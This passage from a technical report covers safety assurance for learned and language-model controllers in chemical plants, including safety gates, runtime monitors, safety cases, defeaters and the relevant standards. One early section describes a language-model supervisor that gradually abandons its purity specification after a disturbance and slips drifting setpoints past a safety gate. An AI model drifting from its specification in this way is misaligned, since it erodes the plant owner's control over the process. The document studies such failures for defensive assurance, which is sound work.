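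The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the specification clashed with the safety limits. The specification set product purity at exactly 0.99, which was also the upper limit, so an overshoot of less than 0.001 counted as a violation. In one operating condition, the gate rejected the first proposal, which was the specification itself, and all 50 runs ended there. Another 221 blocks replaced the specification with itself. The gate was still useful, because 318 blocks replaced a worse proposal with the specification. Before closing the loop, engineers can avoid the clash by moving the setpoint inside the limit by more than the plant's normal overshoot.

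The gate was less effective against gradual drift. After a 20 percent increase in feed flow, the language model sometimes stopped holding the specification and proposed whatever purity the column had drifted to. At one operating condition, this happened in 6 of 10 runs without the gate. Each early proposal looked safe over the next 30 minutes, so the gate accepted it. By the time the gate blocked one, the last accepted setpoint had drifted too. The gate cut the error in the worst runs from 11.5 to 0.77 on Rosenthal's scale, but the column did not return to its specification within the hour in any of the runs he examined. Adding one line to the language model's instructions prevented the drift in all 10 runs.

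The gate made its predictions with a copy of the plant it was protecting, so the study had no model mismatch. On a real column, an error in that copy could lead the gate to approve a harmful setpoint. Rosenthal found that a conventional MPC handled disturbances at known operating conditions about ten times better than the ungated language model. The language model did better only at bringing the column to its specification from unusual starting conditions. An owner should therefore ask whether the plant needs the learned supervisor in normal operation.

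### Turning the register into monitors

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that verification depends on assumptions fixed at design time, and proposes monitoring those assumptions during operation. It also suggests that language models could draft the monitoring rules from requirements and counterexamples. Engineers would still have to check each draft as they would any other safety software.

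Monitors can check the network or the plant. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses ModelPlex, a tool that can generate both kinds from a proved model. Its controller monitors detect commands that break the model's rules, and its model monitors detect measured changes that do not fit the equations. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using their computed assumption as a monitor too. They would check the aircraft's vision network's estimates against it during operation, because proving in advance that the network always satisfies the assumption is infeasible.

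A model monitor for the reactor could predict the temperature six seconds ahead, using the clean value of UA. After a 10 percent loss of heat transfer, integral action holds the reactor at 350 K with coolant at 294.4 K. With coolant that cold, the clean model predicts a drop of about 1.4 K in six seconds, so the monitor would soon show a mismatch. Staff could not tell the cause from the mismatch, because feed 1 percent richer in A has almost the same effect as a 1 percent loss of UA. They would still need the laboratory analysis to distinguish the two.

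A monitor should also track an assumption whose failure usually coincides with a loss of safety, which *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) calls a safety-relevant assumption. If the model is safety-relevant up to an error e₁ and the assumption up to e₂, the chance that the system is still safe after the assumption fails is at most e₁ + e₂. The proof for the reactor stops being valid when UA falls by about 1 percent, but the reactor is still safe at that point. An alarm set at 1 percent would sound for most of the jacket's life, and operators would learn to ignore it.

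The register sets the action limit for UA at a 10 percent loss, well below the 17 percent loss at which a sudden rise of 2 K becomes unrecoverable. Engineers still have to decide how many readings to average. The table compares three choices, assuming that staff calculate UA daily and that each result has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The last column also assumes fouling that lowers UA by 3 points a week, a random error of two standard deviations, a constant measurement error of 2 points, and one day to shut down.

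| Daily readings averaged | Days with a false alarm when the true loss is 7 percent | Average true loss at the alarm, with fouling of 3 points a week | True loss at shutdown in a bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 percent | 10.0 percent | 16.4 percent |
| 4 | 0.1 percent | 10.6 percent | 15.1 percent |
| 16 | Almost none | 13.2 percent | 16.6 percent |

Averaging four readings is the best of these choices, because a single reading gives a false alarm about every 15 days and the average of 16 lags more than a week behind the jacket. With the register's weekly checks, an average of four would lag by a week and a half, during which the jacket could lose another 4.5 points. The owner must therefore pay for daily laboratory analyses or act on single weekly results. Averaging does not remove a constant error, such as a thermometer that always reads 1 K low.

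None of these averages would detect a sudden pump failure. If heat transfer falls by 30 percent while the coolant stays at 300 K, the reactor warms from 350 to about 354 K within one six-second control interval. Even the model monitor would report the problem too late for the jacket to help. A flow sensor on the coolant line would respond sooner, and it should send its signal directly to the safety instrumented system.

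### Changes that require a new audit

CISA warns that changes to a production process can make an AI model less accurate. Monitors will detect some of these changes, but the owner knows about most of them beforehand. The table gives a minimum for each type of change.

| Change | What it can invalidate | Work before the controller returns to closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| New network weights, even after brief retraining | Every proof, test and operating record of the old weights | Repeat the proofs and the test suite, then all the stages from replay |
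| New or recalibrated sensor | The match between live readings and training data | Compare old and new readings, then replay and silent running |
| Work on a valve, pump or chiller | The speed, size or direction of the plant's response | Step test, silent running, then narrow limits |
| New feed, product or operating range | The operating envelope and the disturbance limits | Check the data's coverage, extend the test suite, retrain if needed |
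| Change to the limits, fallback or safety system | The independence of the protection | Trace every sensor and action again, and repeat the handover tests |
| An alarm that nobody can explain | Possibly an assumption missing from the register | Stay on the fallback until somebody finds the cause |

At the ENEOS plant, the same controller stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa presents this as evidence that the controller is robust, and it may be. The announcement does not describe the modifications or any checks before the restart, so it gives another owner no reason to skip the new audit.

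### Operators as an assumption

Many safety arguments rely ultimately on an operator taking over. This claim about people should be in the register, with a tolerance and a check. For the ENEOS tower, an entry might be "an operator restores stable control within ten minutes of the alarm". The stirred-tank reactor runs away too quickly for an operator to respond, so its switch to the fallback has to be automatic.

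According to CISA, AI can make operators less ready in two ways. False alarms can distract them and add to their mental load. Operators who rely on the AI can also miss information the AI fails to detect, and lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. This is guidance from security agencies and includes no measurements of how quickly skills fade.

Suppose a plant has 20 monitors like the one for UA, each acting on single readings. At a true loss of 7 percent, or its equivalent for the other assumptions, the monitors would produce about 490 false alarms a year. If real violations occur once a year, an operator who ignored every alarm would almost always be right. If the monitors acted on averages of four readings instead, they would produce about 10 false alarms a year.

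Operators lose practice when a learned controller works well. Before 2022, operators at Yokkaichi adjusted the tower's valves about 96 times a day. The controller has spared them roughly 140,000 of these adjustments over four years, and operators hired since then may never have made one. Yokogawa lists lower workload and less stress among the benefits, and a manager at ENEOS Materials gives the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for the project. The operators best able to take over from the controller are therefore leaving, and those who remain get less practice.

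The published accounts of ENEOS and Fadhili do not report any test of how well operators take over. An owner can test this by switching the controller off without warning on a training simulator and recording how long each shift team needs to regain control. About 30 successful drills in a row would support a claim that fewer than one takeover in ten fails under the conditions of the drills. Those conditions should include night shifts, several simultaneous alarms and a plant that is already disturbed at handover. Regular periods of manual operation on the real plant would maintain operators' skill, but would lose some of the steam savings from the learned controller.

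## The safety case and the decision to approve

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from one main claim, such as "with the learned controller running, the reactor temperature stays below 355 K". It then divides this claim into smaller ones until each has direct evidence, such as a proof, a set of simulator runs or a maintenance record.

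The assumption register supplies the claims that developers tend to leave out. For example, a proof for the reactor supports the main claim only if UA is within the range the proof covers, so the safety case also needs to claim that UA is within that range and back this with evidence from the plant. If an entry later turns out to be false, the owner can trace which claims depended on it.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

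Developers who follow the AMLAS-RL procedure of Imrie and colleagues build the safety case while they develop the controller. At each stage, they must produce certain documents and part of the argument. If a requirement is not met, they return to an earlier stage.

| Stage | What it must produce | What that could mean for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | The safety requirements that the learned controller has to meet | Limits against both overheating and overcooling, from the hazard analysis |
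| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can build and test | Limits on whole runs, because a single coolant command is rarely safe or unsafe by itself |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements with a justification, and plans for training, internal testing and verification | Ranges for UA, feed and sensor error, taken from the register |
| 4. Model learning | The trained network, a development log and internal test results | One file of weights, with the reward function and the reasons for each design choice |
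| 5. Model verification | Verification results and a log | Proofs, failure searches and tests that the developers have not seen |
| 6. Model deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | Staged commissioning, with the sequence of commands that led to each fault |

A separate team writes the verification plan in stage 3, and the developers may not see it. In the example of the simulated delivery vehicle, this team ran 500 random trials and another 250 that started near the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle, which a model checker then analysed.

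| Measure | Requirement | Developers' test | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal before running out of energy | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to stage 3 because of the failures near the obstacle. The withheld plan exposed these failures, which the developers' own test gave no sign of.

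An auditor should also doubt the result of the random trials. With 500 trials, a measured success rate of 60.8 percent is compatible with a true rate of 57 percent. At the same measured rate, it would take about 10,000 trials to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 60 percent. The second requirement also limits the vehicle to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the tests compare an average with this limit. If half the missions spent no steps there and the other half spent 31, the average of 15.5 would meet the limit even though half the missions broke the requirement.

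The paper also contains errors that a reviewer should catch. Its definitions give a collision the code 2 and arrival at the goal the code 3, but its formulas swap the codes, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. The printed reward subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions. The paper reports a share of 7.56 percent for 1,000 trials, which is impossible because it would mean 75.6 trials. The results suggest that these mistakes are in the write-up and not in the software, but an auditor reviewing a plant's safety case would have to check.

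### What a plant would need in addition

The vehicle example assumes that its simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. No plant simulator is perfect, so a plant's safety case needs another branch on model mismatch, with step tests and an estimate of what the simulator leaves out. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* warns that every verification approach has difficulty specifying and verifying its assumptions about environment and operation.

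AMLAS-RL also assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. For a plant, that evidence includes the hazard analysis, the independent protection and the fallback controller. The owner also needs rules for what to do when the jacket fouls or somebody replaces a sensor years after approval.

The vehicle failed at stage 5, so the example never reached deployment. Imrie and colleagues describe what they would do during deployment, such as recording sequences of behaviour to detect a vehicle that has learned to drive everywhere in reverse. They leave a trial with a physical robot to future work.

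### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why an argument might fail. The philosopher John Pollock developed the idea in his work on reasoning, and engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute adapted it to safety arguments. A defeater can attack an argument in three places:

- the claim, for example "the reactor passed 355 K last March"
- the evidence, for example "the laboratory analyser was out of calibration when staff measured UA"
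- the step from one to the other, for example "the measurements are accurate, but they all come from winter".

The last kind is the easiest to miss because nothing in the documents is wrong. Reviewers can look for it by adding "unless" to each step of the argument and completing the sentence. The developers then answer with new evidence, a change to the design or a weaker claim. The reviewer who raised the defeater should decide whether the answer is good enough, and the safety case should record any unanswered defeaters and their consequences. The number of answered defeaters means little because a single unanswered one can defeat the main claim.

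The table applies this to the reactor's UA assumption. The 16 percent figure is an invented test result, and the 15.1 percent figure is the bad case for a monitor that averages four daily readings.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the learned controller running, fouling will not cause the reactor to pass 355 K after a sudden rise of up to 2 K |
| Evidence from the simulator | With the final weights, and starting 1 K above the setpoint, the controller recovers at heat-transfer losses of up to 16 percent |
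| Evidence from the plant | Staff measure UA daily and shut down when the average of four readings shows a 10 percent loss; in a bad case the true loss is then 15.1 percent |
| Reasoning | The plant shuts down before fouling exceeds what the controller can tolerate |
| Conditions | The feed cannot arrive at double strength, and the coolant reaches 285 K without significant delay |
| Defeater 1, answered | Unless the thermometer reads low, which hides fouling and leaves the reactor warmer than it seems |
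| Defeater 2, open | Unless feed from a new supplier fouls the jacket faster than 3 percentage points a week |

A second thermometer of a different type answers the first defeater, with an automatic shutdown when the two readings differ by more than 1 K. If at least one thermometer is accurate, the error can't exceed 1 K. An error of that size shifts the calculated UA by about 2 points, which the 15.1 percent already allows for, and the simulator runs allowed for it by starting 1 K too warm. But this possible error now uses up the whole allowance for constant errors, so the laboratory has to check its analyser regularly against a sample of known concentration. This check goes in the register.

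The second defeater stays open because nobody has measured fouling with the new feed. With allowances for measurement error, the true loss at the alarm is 14 percent. The average lags by a day and a half and the shutdown takes another day, so the jacket keeps fouling for two and a half days. The argument fails if the jacket loses more than about 5.6 points a week. Two weeks of daily measurements with the new feed, starting from a clean jacket and under conventional control, would give the fouling rate to within about 2 points a week.

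### Approving, restricting or refusing

The owner can approve the controller for the full operating envelope if three conditions are met. First, every assumption that could lead to a hazard must have a tolerance and a check that gives warning before the tolerance is used up. Second, the evidence must come from the exact weights that will run. Third, no defeater to a safety claim can remain open.

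If a defeater is open, the owner can still approve the controller for a narrower envelope that excludes the doubtful condition, provided the plant can enforce the restriction. The reactor could run on its present feed until the fouling trial of the new feed is done, as long as nobody can connect a tank of new feed without a release from the process engineer. A rule that operators should "avoid unusual feeds" would not count as enforcement.

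A restriction that covers only starting conditions can fail. The delivery vehicle's owner might forbid missions that start within 0.3 metres of the obstacle, where the tests went badly, but a vehicle that starts elsewhere can still drive into that area. A plant can likewise drift into an excluded condition, so the restriction has to apply to every state the controller may reach, and the fallback has to take over before the plant enters an excluded one.

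Refusal is the right decision when the doubtful condition can't be kept out, or when an error in the assumption would leave no time to respond. Some findings should also block approval whatever the controller's average performance:

- a violation of a safety limit in any test inside the envelope, until somebody has explained and corrected it
- weights that differ from those in the proofs and tests
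- a simulator that nobody has compared with the plant in the conditions that matter
- protection that relies on the same sensor, model or equipment as the controller, where one fault could disable both
- a fallback that fails in the condition that triggers it
- a pass mark that somebody changed after seeing the results.

A controller that saves 40 percent of the steam is a better investment than one that saves 5 percent, but the saving is not evidence for or against any of these findings. The decision record should therefore keep the business benefit separate from the safety argument.

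### Who should be independent of whom

The people who write the hidden tests should be independent of the developers, as in AMLAS-RL. In the vehicle example, however, both teams used the same simulator. A plant should avoid this by running some of its hidden tests on the independently built second model.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) republishes the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged. It suggests keeping training and test data apart, if necessary by giving the testing to a separate team or organisation. If a monitor itself uses AI, its developers should justify how independent it is of the controller. The report also lists ways to make redundant networks less alike, such as using different teams, training data, sensors and hardware.

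The person who approves the controller should not be responsible for the project's budget or schedule, and the auditor's fee should not depend on the result. Operators need a way to report concerns directly to the approver, because they may know of problems, such as a sticking valve, that a project manager would like to deal with later.

### Do safety cases expose weak assumptions?

Critics think safety cases mainly confirm decisions already made. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She proposed that they try to show that it is unsafe instead.

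The best-known evidence for this view is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards and left over 40 percent of the hazards open. The review blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The Texas City relief review similarly gave the refinery a written reason not to prepare for an overfill.

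Supporters can point to cases where writing the argument down exposed a problem. The vehicle's verification team found a failure that its developers had missed. When Gaaloul and colleagues wrote out a satellite's assumptions, this exposed errors in the design documents. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter, rename them "risk cases", and ensure that people would use them.

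These individual histories suggest that timing matters, though they do not establish how often safety cases succeed or fail. Imrie and colleagues designed AMLAS-RL for use throughout development, and contrast it with a safety case for a small self-driving car in which three AMLAS stages were applied to a finished controller. A weak assumption is hard to correct once the controller is finished.

An auditor can look for signs that approval was decided in advance. If the owner announced the start date before the first draft of the safety case, and no defeater ever changed the design, the review was probably a formality. The owner can also deliberately insert an error, such as a wrong UA in one calculation, and see whether the reviewers find it.

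### The functional-safety standards

Under IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, the risk analysis has to record its assumptions, including how often each safety function will be needed, and the owner has to compare that figure with experience. A learned controller can make the figure wrong by changing how often demands occur. In the earlier calculation, it was acceptable for the protection to fail on one demand in 880 because demands came only about every 11 years. If the new controller causes one every year, the owner should expect a runaway every 880 years instead of every 10,000.

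Fink and colleagues observed that IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems, and this still appears to be true. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), issued that February, collects all parts of the standard, but the main part is the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment. A vendor who cites "IEC 61511:2026" is therefore citing the collection, not a new edition.

The more general IEC 61508 is being revised. The 2010 edition's entry on AI covers only its use for fault correction. Analog Devices, a chip maker, describes the restriction more broadly in its blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, saying that the edition does not recommend AI above SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. Voting on the third edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*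 (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The third edition adds requirements on the independence of people who carry out safety assurance. For the software part, IEC lists new requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and a separate annex with guidance on data-driven systems.

The new edition's coverage of AI depends on three technology classes from TR 5469. Class I technology can follow existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. Under a draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, the general part of IEC 61508 applies to class I, and it applies to class II when used with the planned ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's draft for the software part also mentions class III, so an auditor should check the final wording.

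TR 5469 also classifies AI by usage level. A learned controller in the control layer would normally be at level C, which covers AI that is outside the safety function but can still affect it, for example by changing the demand rate. Level C allows learning only during development. A controller that keeps learning in operation would have to be at level D, where separation ensures that the AI has no effect on the safety function.

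The technical report is non-binding guidance. It recommends defining the assumptions and limits of simulators used for testing and comparing their results with reality. It also advises owners to consider intervening when field data show that an assumption behind the safety argument no longer holds.

TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 sets requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, including requirements for conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

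### European law and nuclear regulators

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The maker's risk assessment must also include foreseeable changes in that behaviour. The wording leaves unclear whether the rule covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. A controller with no safety function may fall outside it.

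The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production as such. AI in products covered by other EU safety laws can also be high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in these products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

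Nuclear regulators start from their general rules on safety analysis. In 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a non-binding joint paper that advises designers to consider the consequences of an AI failure and how much autonomy the AI has. The IAEA sets international safety standards but does not license plants.

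The table compares what each framework requires or recommends. The nuclear entries come from the NRC's quality-assurance criteria, ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, the CNSC's rules on deterministic safety analysis and the IAEA's general requirements for safety assessment. None of the four was written specifically for learned controllers.

| Framework | Identifying assumptions | Testing them |
|---|---|---|
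| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | The hazard analysis covers foreseeable circumstances and records its results | Validation of the safety functions, with no specific method for trained networks |
| IEC 61511 | Yes, including expected demand rates | Demand and failure rates, by comparison with operation |
| TR 5469 | Yes, as guidance | Yes, as guidance, including checks on simulators |
| TS 22440 | Planned requirements on risk factors and methods | Depends on the final text |
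| EU Machinery Regulation | Through the maker's risk assessment | Outside assessment of learned safety functions, but no test of each assumption |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, about what the data represent and about key design choices | The system against measures set in advance, but not each assumption |
| NRC | Through the documented design basis | Design review, alternative calculation or testing, by people who did not do the original design |
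| ONR | Yes, including areas of optimism and uncertainty | Studies of how sensitive the conclusions are to the assumptions |
| CNSC | Yes, with a justification for each | Validation of the computer programs used in the analysis |
| IAEA | Through an analysis of uncertainty | Sensitivity analysis and validation of computer programs |
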